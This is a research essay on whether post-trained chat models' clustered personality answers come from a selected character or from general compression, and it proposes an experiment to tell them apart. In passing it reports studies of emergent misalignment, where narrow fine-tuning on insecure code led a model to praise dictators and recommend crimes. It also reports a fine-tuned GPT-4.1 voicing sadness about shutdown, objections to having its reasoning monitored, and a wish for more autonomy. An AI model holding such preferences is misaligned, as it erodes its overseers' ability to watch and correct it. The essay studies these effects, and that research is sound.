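If agreeableness and neuroticism correlate at −0.4 and have the human standard deviations given earlier (0.72 and 0.88), a model that becomes half a point more agreeable should become about a quarter of a point less neurotic.

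### Changing one trait at a time

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. To find a *persona vector*, researchers average the activations when a model expresses a trait and subtract the average when it expresses the opposite trait. Steering means adding this vector to the activations while the model writes. Chen and colleagues used the method for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) applied a version of it to the Big Five personality traits.

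They pushed each trait up and down in 13 chat models and scored the replies to everyday situations, such as coming across children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. The trait they pushed usually changed in proportion to the push, but other traits changed too. Among people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. The models matched this pattern in 46% of cases. Agreeableness and conscientiousness matched the human pattern in 10 of the 13 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness did so in only one.

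It is hard to tell how far 46% is from chance. A case counted as a match only if all of its correlations, up to four, had the right sign. With four independent correlations, chance alone would produce a match 6% of the time, but if the four were always right or wrong together, the rate would be 50%.

A better match could still arise without a simulated character. Blas and colleagues built the vectors from short statements that a language model wrote while playing, for example, an agreeable person. If that person also came across as calm, the agreeableness vector contained some calmness too. The model may link kindness with calm because the two often occur together in text. To rule this out, researchers could remove from each vector whatever it shares with the other four, then check whether the other traits still change.

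Kumar and colleagues tried something similar with advice. A less sycophantic adviser should challenge people more readily, but steering Olmo 3 away from sycophancy raised the share of warranted challenges only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a vector built from constructive challenges raised it to 39%. The model could evidently challenge people more often, but making it less sycophantic had little effect on how often it did.

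### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they registered in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

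This control makes a character explanation attractive. A person who slips security holes into code without mentioning them is probably malicious, while a person who does it for a class is not. If training makes a language model more likely to answer as the kind of speaker who would have written the examples, as in the persona selection model, it also makes the malicious speaker's other opinions more likely to appear. Nadaf contrasts this with an account without a persona, in which training for the narrow task happens to alter parts of the network that also affect unrelated answers.

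Researchers later looked for the malicious speaker inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a few recurring components, or *features*, that people can often interpret. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that one feature pushed the model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. In the pre-training text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and amplifying it made the model write like a comically evil character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web pages most closely linked to these features contained stories of villains and domination.

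Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words of the reply were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. The directions found this way in four subject areas overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

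The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, which makes the result less impressive. Betley's control result also didn't replicate in this model. Versions trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

Associations in text could also explain much of this. Malicious code, criminal advice and praise for tyrants may appear on the same websites, so training on one could make the others more likely. The result would be a stereotype, which fits the comically evil voice. A malicious character, however, would often hide its intentions. If the fine-tuned model disguised its flawed code more carefully whenever the prompt mentioned an expert reviewer, without training on any such examples, that would be hard to explain by associations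 alone.

Emergent misalignment also shows that fine-tuning can introduce a new character without making the answers cluster. If fine-tuning had moved nearly all the probability to a villain, most answers should have been villainous, but at least 80% were not. The model's answers to those questions probably became more varied than they were before fine-tuning.

### Backstories and tastes nobody trained

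*What am I, if not an AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author used reinforcement learning to stop two small chat models from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying what they should claim to be instead. Mistral 7B converged on a Catholic American woman, usually named Maria. Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied more and mostly described rural, working-class Americans, but questions about an ordinary day repeatedly produced a park ranger called Emily. When the question also ruled out being human, Mistral claimed to be a house cat.

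The reward also favoured engaging and coherent replies, so a vivid life story scored well. Maria may just be the one that Mistral's training happened to produce, rather than a persona that was already present behind the Assistant. In that case she is both a character and a product of compression.

The models' political answers also fit their backstories poorly. After the training, both models answered political questions more directly and became more progressive on most topics, which most people wouldn't expect of the rural, working-class Americans in the backstories. Some of the Assistant's outlook may have survived the training, or the backstories may not have affected the political answers at all.

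Repeating the training several times, with a simple pass or fail for not claiming to be an AI, would show whether Maria reappears. The author could also ask the original Mistral model to play a Catholic American woman named Maria. If it supplied the same job, family and opinions, these details would come from a stereotype that a prompt alone could call up.

*Consciousness Cluster* trained GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples to claim that it was conscious while still calling itself an AI, then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. After training, the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objections to people monitoring its reasoning, and a desire for more autonomy. Instructing the ordinary GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally moved its preferences in the same directions, and much further.

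Before the extra training, then, GPT-4.1 seems to have already had an idea of what a conscious AI would want. It could have learned this from science fiction and philosophy, which often connect consciousness with a wish to survive. This is evidence of a mental model of conscious AIs, but not of a lasting character. Preferences that rarely appear in writing about conscious machines would be better evidence of a lasting character. Fictional machines often want a physical body, but GPT-4.1 showed no clear change in wanting one, so it didn't simply adopt the whole stereotype.

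Claude's tastes are a less controlled example. It tends to name *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *The Remains of the Day* as favourite books, San Francisco and Kyoto as dream cities, and a Subaru Outback as its preferred car. Anthropic presumably didn't train it to like any of these. Compression alone would favour the most common answers, and the Outback isn't the most common car. The list reads more like the tastes of one well-educated Californian, as we would expect if training a model's values and tone also selected the sort of person who has them.

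But a thoughtful, liberal tone may make each of these answers more likely separately, without a single simulated person producing them all. Claude's occasional false claims about its own life suggest this. It has claimed to be Italian-American while discussing the restaurant chain Olive Garden, and to be a former postdoc while discussing gifts for a new one. These details fit the topic of each conversation better than they fit a single biography. To test for a single simulated person, a developer could change one of the values in training and see whether the tastes change together. If the model is simulating one person, the new combination of tastes should match how tastes occur together in surveys of people, including combinations that people seldom write about.

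### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Each persona vector above describes one trait. *The Assistant Axis* maps a range of characters and finds where the default Assistant lies among them. It studies Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model judged how fully each reply adopted the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't adopt it enough. They then averaged the activations from a middle layer over the remaining replies to get a *role vector* for each role, or two vectors for some roles, one for full and one for partial role-playing.

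Next they used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the role vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The first direction had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and characters such as bard and ghost at the other. The roles lined up along it in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

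The default Assistant sat almost at the evaluator end. If the roles' positions on the first direction run from 0 to 1, the Assistant was only 0.03 from the end, while it was much nearer the middle on the next nine. The researchers then defined the axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average Assistant activations − average of the role vectors

The second average included only the vectors for full role-playing. The resulting axis pointed in much the same direction as the first principal component.

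The choice of roles probably influenced the result, since a language model helped write the list and included many fantastical characters. A list of 275 office jobs might have produced a different main direction. But a separate analysis of 240 traits gave a similar contrast, with calm, methodical and conscientious at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

Steering along the axis changed how the chat models presented themselves. Without steering, Qwen identified itself as Qwen even when the prompt told it to be a debugger. When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Models also moved away from the Assistant end without steering, especially in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. If position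 on this axis affects personality scores, a questionnaire given after such a conversation should produce a different profile from one given after an hour of coding.

### The same direction in base models

The researchers also passed the chat version's role-playing replies through Gemma's base model and repeated the analysis. The principal components were nearly identical. This suggests that pre-training had already produced the main distinctions between characters, although some of the similarity must come from running the same text through both models.

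Steering was a stronger test. The researchers took the axis from chat models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as the base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models more often wrote as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The imagined speakers also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Gemma's speakers became less anxious and less outgoing, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

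The friendliness and calm match the usual chatbot profile on Big Five questionnaires, but Llama's loss of curiosity does not, because chat models tend to score very high on openness. The helpful professional in the base model therefore explains at most part of the profile, and the rest must come from post-training or the questionnaire itself.

The axis shows that a network represents how much a speaker resembles the Assistant, and that changing this representation changes the speaker. It doesn't show that the role narrows the answers, because the study measured where the answers moved but not how much they varied. Each role vector is an average over hundreds of replies, and thirty identical replies can have the same average as thirty very different ones.

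### What other personas share with the Assistant

Earlier evidence left open whether the Assistant's traits show through when a model plays somebody else. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for those traits inside Gemma 3 4B. The model replied to emotional messages as itself and as four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories about characters with the same range of emotions.

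One feature, which when amplified makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from every persona, including the dog. Nearly all the features linked to the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own content, while a story character does not keep that core.

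However, every persona was answering a user who had just expressed a feeling, and nobody spoke to the story characters that way. A feature for comforting the person one is talking to would show the same pattern even if it did not belong to the Assistant. Asking for a story in which a character answers the same emotional messages would separate the two explanations.

Personas with quite different values may also share some of the machinery for choosing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and gave each task a utility, a score for how strongly the model preferred it. They then trained a *linear probe*, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the activations:

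predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the model's activations right after it reads a task, and the probe learns the weights and the constant b. For Gemma 3 27B in its default role, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks that were not used to train the probe.

Gilg and colleagues then applied the same probe while Gemma played other personas. The probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with an evil persona's preferences, even though those preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. A probe that had only learned what the Assistant likes should have predicted them slightly worse than chance. Steering along the probe's direction also worked for all six personas they tried. By adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other, they could raise how often a given task was chosen from about 5% to about 95%.

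This suggests that part of the network represents what the current speaker likes, whoever that speaker is. The result supports the idea that the model simulates characters with preferences, since a list of the Assistant's favourite tasks couldn't produce it. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6% of the variation, and the probe barely transferred between the Assistant and a version of the larger Qwen 3.5 122B fine-tuned to be a sadist. Steering didn't work on that model either. The researchers also found no clear set of preferences common to all the personas, which is evidence against one hidden character behind them.

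The result is weak evidence about narrowness, because a probe's predictions could correlate highly with a model's average preferences whether the model nearly always makes the same choice or its choices vary.

### Greater certainty about its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured narrowness more directly in *From Simulation to Enaction*, using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. The first is equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 equally likely tokens, and the second among about 5.7.

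Web text differs from chat replies in many ways, so the researchers also had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model's predictions were most certain on its own answers. For models with about 70 billion parameters, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, or roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times as many effective options when reading other models' text. The smallest models showed almost no difference.

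Llama's base model predicted the chat version's text no better than it predicted the other models' text. In Olmo 3 32B, the effect was nearly absent from the base model, even on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Preference training then extended it to other formats.

These results rule out a compression that narrows every output equally. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that post-trained models have begun to enact the Assistant rather than merely simulate it, and that simulating anyone else brings uncertainty. Consistent with this, Llama was most certain when it had written the text as the default Assistant and was reading it in that role.

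The researchers also discuss a plainer explanation. Post-training usually adjusts only the assistant's side of a conversation, so any sharpening should be strongest there. A model's own text also contains few surprises for it, and even base models become more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens. When the researchers steered Llama's internal representation of surprise, its uncertainty changed accordingly. But in a chat format, uncertainty fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as the model had predicted, so a lack of surprises can't fully explain the drop.

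The persona results don't clearly favour a special tie to the Assistant either. When Llama wrote and read text in the same non-default persona, it was only slightly less certain than as the Assistant. If the Assistant's settled personality produced the certainty, the drop should have been larger. A model whose output had narrowed in every role would show the same small drop, although a pirate may also be an unusually predictable speaker. Fine-tuning a model equally heavily on another role, such as a quarrelsome customer, would show whether the Assistant's slightly greater certainty comes from its character or from the amount of training on that role.

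Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked both versions of Llama to name an example from each of eight categories, such as a food, a sport or a chemical element, 50 times each. The chat version concentrated on fewer choices in every category. A character could well have a favourite food, but it is harder to see why a helpful personality should keep choosing the same chemical element. This result favours compression as the explanation for at least part of the narrowing.

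### Moving a model along the axis

A network may still represent alternatives that are missing from its narrow answers. Kumar and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from Olmo 3's activations before it replied, whether a request called for support, challenge or practical help. Averaged over the three kinds, the probe was right 65% of the time, while the model's replies took the right approach only 31% of the time. A probe that saw only the input embeddings, the network's initial encoding of the words, reached 60%. Much of the information was therefore easy to read from the request, and the model may not have used it. Still, varied activations can evidently lead to uniform replies, so researchers who want to explain narrow answers have to measure the answers as well as the activations.

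Researchers could use the Assistant Axis to steer a base model towards the Assistant end in small steps, collecting many completed questionnaires at each step in a format that a base model can follow. They would record the mean and variance of the answers to each item. If the role causes the narrowness, the base model's answers should move towards the chat model's and also become less varied. If the means move but the variance hardly changes, the role explains where the answers cluster but not how tightly.

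The share of the narrowing that the role can produce would be

(V_base − V_steered) / (V_base − V_chat)

where each V is the variance of the answers to an item. If the variance is 1.2 in the base model, 0.3 in the chat model and 0.5 in the steered base model, the role can produce 78% of the narrowing.

Averages near the ends of the scale would distort this figure. On a five-point scale, answers that average m can have a variance of at most (m − 1)(5 − m), which is 4 when the average is 3 but only 1.11 when it is 4.7. It would help to divide each variance by its maximum, or to choose items whose averages stay near the middle. *PERSONA* (2026) gives another reason to avoid the extremes. Steering changed most Big Five scores roughly in proportion to its strength, but a vector for dependability stopped raising conscientiousness, probably because the model was already near its limit.

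Steering could also narrow the answers simply by disturbing the network, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with random directions of the same length. Vectors for other roles would be a useful comparison too. If steering towards a pirate narrows the answers as much as steering towards the Assistant, any fixed speaker is enough to narrow them. The model's choices of a number between 1 and 10 should stay as varied as before in either case, unless the vector narrows output generally.

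Steering the chat model away from the Assistant is a less decisive test than steering the base model, because the chat model may become a different character with equally settled answers. Some of the data needed for the base-model test already exist. *The Assistant Axis* collected 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength and sorted them by the speaker's job or traits. Counting the different jobs and traits at each strength would give a first indication of whether the Assistant's role narrows a base model's answers.

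## What experiment would separate the two readings?

Steering could show that the Assistant's role can narrow a base model's answers, but not that it did so when a company trained its chat model. A laboratory could come closer to finding out by comparing chat models with base models and with people in the same role, and by including a task where character should make no difference. The design proposed below combines parts of existing studies that nobody seems to have run together.

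### Who takes the tests

The models are four checkpoints from one open family: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and the finished chat model. Each takes every test once with no role and once as "a helpful AI assistant", to check whether naming the role is enough to move the base model's answers to the chat model's cluster. All four run at a temperature of 1 without top-p. Karouzos and colleagues ran all their checkpoints at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, which treats the checkpoints equally but makes all the answers less varied before they are measured.

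The human part of the experiment needs two groups. One answers as themselves, and the other is told in a single sentence to answer as a helpful AI assistant would, because detailed rules about tone could create a cluster by themselves. Both groups repeat the tests about four weeks later. The differences between role-players show how much freedom the role leaves, and the differences between one role-player's two attempts are the standard for judging the differences among one chatbot's thirty forms. Davey and colleagues note that they could not resample their human writers as they did their models, and a retest is the nearest substitute.

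Both sides need an identical pipeline, with prompts that a base model can follow.

### The tasks

The questionnaire should have equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements, to separate traits from response styles. The open-ended task could use the Reddit requests for advice that Kumar and colleagues collected, since a sensible adviser would comfort some of those people and challenge others. People and models should write to the same length, and the judge shouldn't know who wrote what. The judge should come from a different family than the models it judges. Krishna and colleagues left the chat versions of GLM out of their trait experiment because their judge was a GLM model, and language-model judges can favour text from their own family.

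In the third task, participants make a choice unrelated to character: they pick a number, a colour or a first name. A number from 1 to 5 is especially useful because the possible answers are the same digits as on a rating scale. If a chat model has simply become more likely to type "3", it will also pick 3 more often here, where there is no statement about personality to rate.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 families of open models for random numbers, with ranges from 1–5 to 1–100. In all 15 families where both the base and post-trained versions gave usable answers, the post-trained version chose less evenly. For numbers up to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B would need to move only 14% of its probability to make every number equally likely. The post-trained version would need to move 97%, because it gave nearly all of its probability to 17. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models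 at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had already reported, based on sampled answers, that base models choose more evenly.

Ansari calculated the probabilities instead of sampling. For each number n,

P(n) = Σ [probability of n's tokens, in order] × [probability of stopping there]

where the sum covers n written with and without a space in front. Without the stopping term, the probability of "1" would include answers that go on to become "17". As a check, Ansari also sampled 5,000 replies from a small Qwen model. Its favourite number made up 58.7% of the valid replies, compared with a calculated 57.9%. The same method works for a single rating from 1 to 5, so a laboratory can find a checkpoint's exact distribution for any one statement. It still has to sample whole questionnaires, because earlier answers affect later ones.

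### Is a random number really neutral?

People don't choose numbers evenly either. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka argued that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, and an assistant eager to do the task well might do the same.

Post-training also changed which numbers the models avoided. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as other numbers, while post-trained models chose them at most an eighth as often as they would in an even spread. Sharpening a nearly even distribution could magnify small preferences, but it would be odd if nearly every model had a small preference against round numbers. So post-training seems to move answers as well as narrow them, even on a task that has little to do with personality. If questionnaire answers cluster in a new place after post-training, that is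 therefore weaker evidence of a character than it first appears.

Agreement between models needs the same caution. When post-trained models picked a number from 1 to 5, the favourite was 3 in 30 of 33 tests. For ranges above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests. Models from different companies can evidently agree on a five-option question without sharing a character, so their agreement on a five-point rating scale isn't very surprising.

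A single neutral question could therefore mislead. The laboratory should use at least 30, and some should avoid the word "random", for example by asking which of five identical boxes to open. Using more questions also makes the average more precise. If the loss of variety has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats across questions, the standard error of the average is 0.23 with three questions and 0.07 with 30.

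### What to measure

The *location* of the cluster is the average trait score, corrected for response bias. Its movement during post-training is

shift = (chat model's mean − base model's mean) / standard deviation among people

*Answering the persona, not the person* used a similar formula to compare synthetic respondents with the real participants. Across its 15 questions, the average absolute difference was 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. The laboratory should also record whether the chat model and the base model have the same most likely answer to each statement, because sharpening can't change the ranking of answers by probability.

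The *variance ratio* here is the variance of the chat model's answers divided by the variance of answers from a reference, which can be the base model, different role-players, or the same role-players retested. All three ratios are worth reporting because each measures something different.

*Effective dimensionality* can help distinguish a settled speaker from a blend. The laboratory can calculate it with the earlier formula, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ are the eigenvalues of the correlations between statements across completed forms. In the earlier example of speakers A and B, ten statements have an effective dimensionality of about 6.7, because the answers all depend on which speaker is filling in the form. If training selects A, only A's independent fluctuations remain and the figure rises to 10. A rise in dimensionality together with a fall in variance would suggest one speaker. The laboratory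 can calculate the equivalent human figure from the changes between people's first and second forms, since subtracting one from the other removes the lasting differences between people.

But this measure needs many forms. If answers to the 60 statements were independent, 50 forms would give an effective dimensionality of only about 27, because chance correlations make the answers look related. With 500 forms, it would be about 54. Every arm should therefore contribute the same number of forms. With small human groups, it would be safer to analyse the five trait scores than the 60 answers.

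To compare narrowing across tasks, the laboratory can use entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each answer:

loss = H(base model) − H(chat model)

excess narrowing = average loss on questionnaire items − average loss on neutral questions

The questionnaire items and neutral questions should have the same number of options and similar entropy in the base model. Otherwise the same sharpening could reduce their entropy by different amounts.

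Finally, *transfer* measures whether a trait carries over from the questionnaire to the advice:

transfer = shift in the advice / (r × shift on the questionnaire)

Both shifts are in human standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two measures among people who answered as themselves. A value of 1 means the trait carries over as strongly as it does in people. If r is 0.2 and post-training raises agreeableness by one standard deviation on the questionnaire, the advice should become more agreeable by 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting such a small shift reliably would take nearly 400 replies per checkpoint, even if the replies were independent. Averaging each person's advice over many requests should raise r and make the test more sensitive.

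### The order of analysis

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers first register how they will check the questionnaire and then, once it has passed, register the main experiment. For this design, the steps could be as follows.

1. Exclude tests in which valid answers get less than 10% of the probability, the limit Ansari used, and estimate response bias from the reversed statements.
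2. Check whether the questionnaire measures the same traits in people and models. Lin requires evidence of this, called *measurement invariance*, before anyone compares their average scores. If the check fails, the laboratory can still compare how the checkpoints answer individual statements, but it can't say that a model is more agreeable than people.
3. Measure the loss on the neutral questions, before anyone looks at the character tasks.
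4. Calculate the excess narrowing on the questionnaire and the variance ratio against retested role-players.
5. Measure the location of the cluster and test whether the traits transfer to the advice.
6. Use the two intermediate checkpoints to find out when each change occurred.

The three main tests would be excess narrowing, the variance ratio against retested role-players, and transfer, and everything else would be exploratory. Running three tests raises the chance that one will look significant by accident. Lin suggests the Holm correction, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2, and the last below 0.05.

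### What each result would mean

| Result | What it would mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Answers narrow equally on neutral and character tasks | General compression is enough to explain the tightness | Whether the cluster also moved further than sharpening allows |
| Answers narrow only on character tasks, at a new location | Training selected a character, if the same traits appear in the advice | If they don't appear, whether training rewarded a way of filling in forms |
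| Answers are no narrower than those of people in the same role | Playing an assistant is enough to explain the tightness | Whether people's answers also cluster in the same place |
| The base model already has the cluster | The training text or the question produced it | A checkpoint from before developers added instruction data |
| Answers narrow everywhere, but more on character tasks, and traits partly carry over | Both processes are probably at work | How much of the narrowing is general |

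The second result is already unlikely in its pure form, since all 15 of Ansari's pairs narrowed on a neutral task. It is still unclear whether answers narrow more on character tasks. Suppose the base model's answers to questionnaire items have an average entropy of 1.4 nats, equivalent to about four equally common answers, and the chat model's have 0.5 nats, equivalent to fewer than two. If the loss on matched neutral questions is 0.6 nats, general compression could account for about two-thirds of the 0.9-nat loss on the questionnaire. A character or a rewarded style could explain the other third.

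The third result could occur alongside any of the others. A chat model's answers may vary much less than its base model's and still vary as much as those of a person playing an assistant. We would then need to explain the base model's wide spread, and the obvious explanation would be that it blends different speakers.

### How many answers does each arm need?

For independent and roughly normal answers, the natural logarithm of a sample variance has a standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)). To compare two arms, we combine their errors:

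standard error = √(2/(n₁ − 1) + 2/(n₂ − 1))

With 50 answers in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the log variances is √(4/49), or 0.286. If one variance is half the other, their logarithms differ by ln 2, or 0.693, which is about 2.4 standard errors. An observed ratio of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.88, so the laboratory could say that the answers had narrowed, but not precisely by how much.

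Fifty answers per arm is also slightly too few for a planned test. If one arm's true variance were half the other's, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 68% of the time at the usual 5% level. Raising that to 80% takes 67 answers per arm. The same number works for retests of people, because half the variance of the changes between two attempts estimates one person's variance, and 67 returning participants estimate it about as precisely as 67 runs of a model. Any improvement that everybody shares doesn't affect the variance of the changes. If one person in five fails to return, the laboratory must recruit 84 people per group.

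Single ratings can need far larger samples because they are often far from normally distributed. The standard error depends on the kurtosis κ, which measures how much the variance depends on rare, extreme answers. Each arm contributes roughly (κ − 1)/n to the squared standard error, and κ is 3 for a normal distribution. A model that answers "4" 90% of the time and "5" otherwise has a κ of about 8.1. With 50 such answers per arm, a halved variance would lie only about 1.3 standard errors from equality, and a reliable test would need more than 230 per arm. This is a good reason to calculate the models' single ratings exactly and to use sampled forms mainly for trait scores.

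Lin mentions another way to decide how many times to run a model: continue until the 95% confidence interval for its mean is within ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.59, that takes about 34 runs, which is a sensible number for locating a cluster but too few to test its width reliably.

### Fifty answers from one model

Fifty forms from one checkpoint show how much that checkpoint's answers vary, but not what post-training usually does. Similarly, tossing one bent coin 5,000 times would show very precisely how bent it is, but not whether other coins are bent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes this distinction in statistical terms. Answers from separate sessions may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from 50 people are, because they all come from the same network with the same training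 history.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, shows how much this matters. It is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between models. With m answers from each model,

effective sample size = total number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

If ten models each give 50 answers and the ICC is 0.5, the 500 answers estimate the average across models about as well as 20 independent answers would. Lin uses the term *pseudoreplication* for treating all 500 as independent. Lin also advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to describe those models without generalising to others.

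The four checkpoints aren't independent models, because each later one inherits its predecessor's weights. With one family, the experiment is a detailed case study. To generalise, researchers would have to repeat it in other families and treat each family as one observation. If post-training had no consistent effect, five families would all change in the same direction about 6% of the time, and seven would less than 2% of the time. Testing seven is feasible, since *Coopshift* (2026) compared a base, a fine-tuned and a further-trained checkpoint from each of seven families. But two of those families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, come from the same institute, so the seven aren't fully independent.

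### What is feasible in 2026

Anyone can already download the checkpoints without applying for access. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists all four stages of OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the equivalent stages of OLMo 3 at 7 billion and OLMo 3.1 at 32 billion. OLMo 2 is probably the better starting point, because OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model comes from the Think model, which is already narrowed. Repeating the experiment with OLMo 3 would then show whether the result depends on which model the Instruct model comes from.

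Another option is Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion parameters that uses 2.8 billion per token. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), its developers released checkpoints from pre-training, mid-training, long-context training and all three post-training stages. If the base model already had the cluster, the pre-training checkpoint could serve the same purpose as Arcee's TrueBase.

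Larger open models are also becoming available. In September 2026, an institute in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the release includes intermediate checkpoints. Before using them, a laboratory would have to check that they cover each stage of post-training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models released in November. All five are base models, so they could only help show whether a cluster exists before post-training.

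*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) covers much of the human side of the experiment. It recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system, and suggests a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. Its baselines measure ability by the percentage of people a system outperforms, which takes only one score per person, so measuring steadiness also requires the retest.

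*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the testing conditions, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A report on this experiment should also include how often the role-players had used chatbots.

### What would remain unsettled

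People role-playing an AI assistant will have learned what one sounds like partly from chatbots. If their answers match the chat model's, the role itself may produce such answers, or people may be copying the cluster the experiment is meant to explain. Recruiting some people who have seldom used a chatbot would help, but they may rely on films instead.

With this design, some kinds of sharpening would also be hard to distinguish from a character. Sharpening whole questionnaires can select a consistent minority speaker, as in the example of speaker A, and that speaker's traits might then carry over to other tasks. The only sign of sharpening would be excess consistency, and the retested role-players may be a poor guide to how much such a character should vary.

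Comparing checkpoints can show which training stage changed the answers, but not whether the examples or the method caused the change, because supervised fine-tuning and preference training differ in both. To separate the two, the laboratory would have to train new copies of the base model, varying the examples and the method one at a time.

The results might not apply to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, whose developers don't publish the base models. The companies could run the same experiment internally, and nearly all the extra work would be the sessions with human participants. Two groups of 84 people would need at most 336 sessions.
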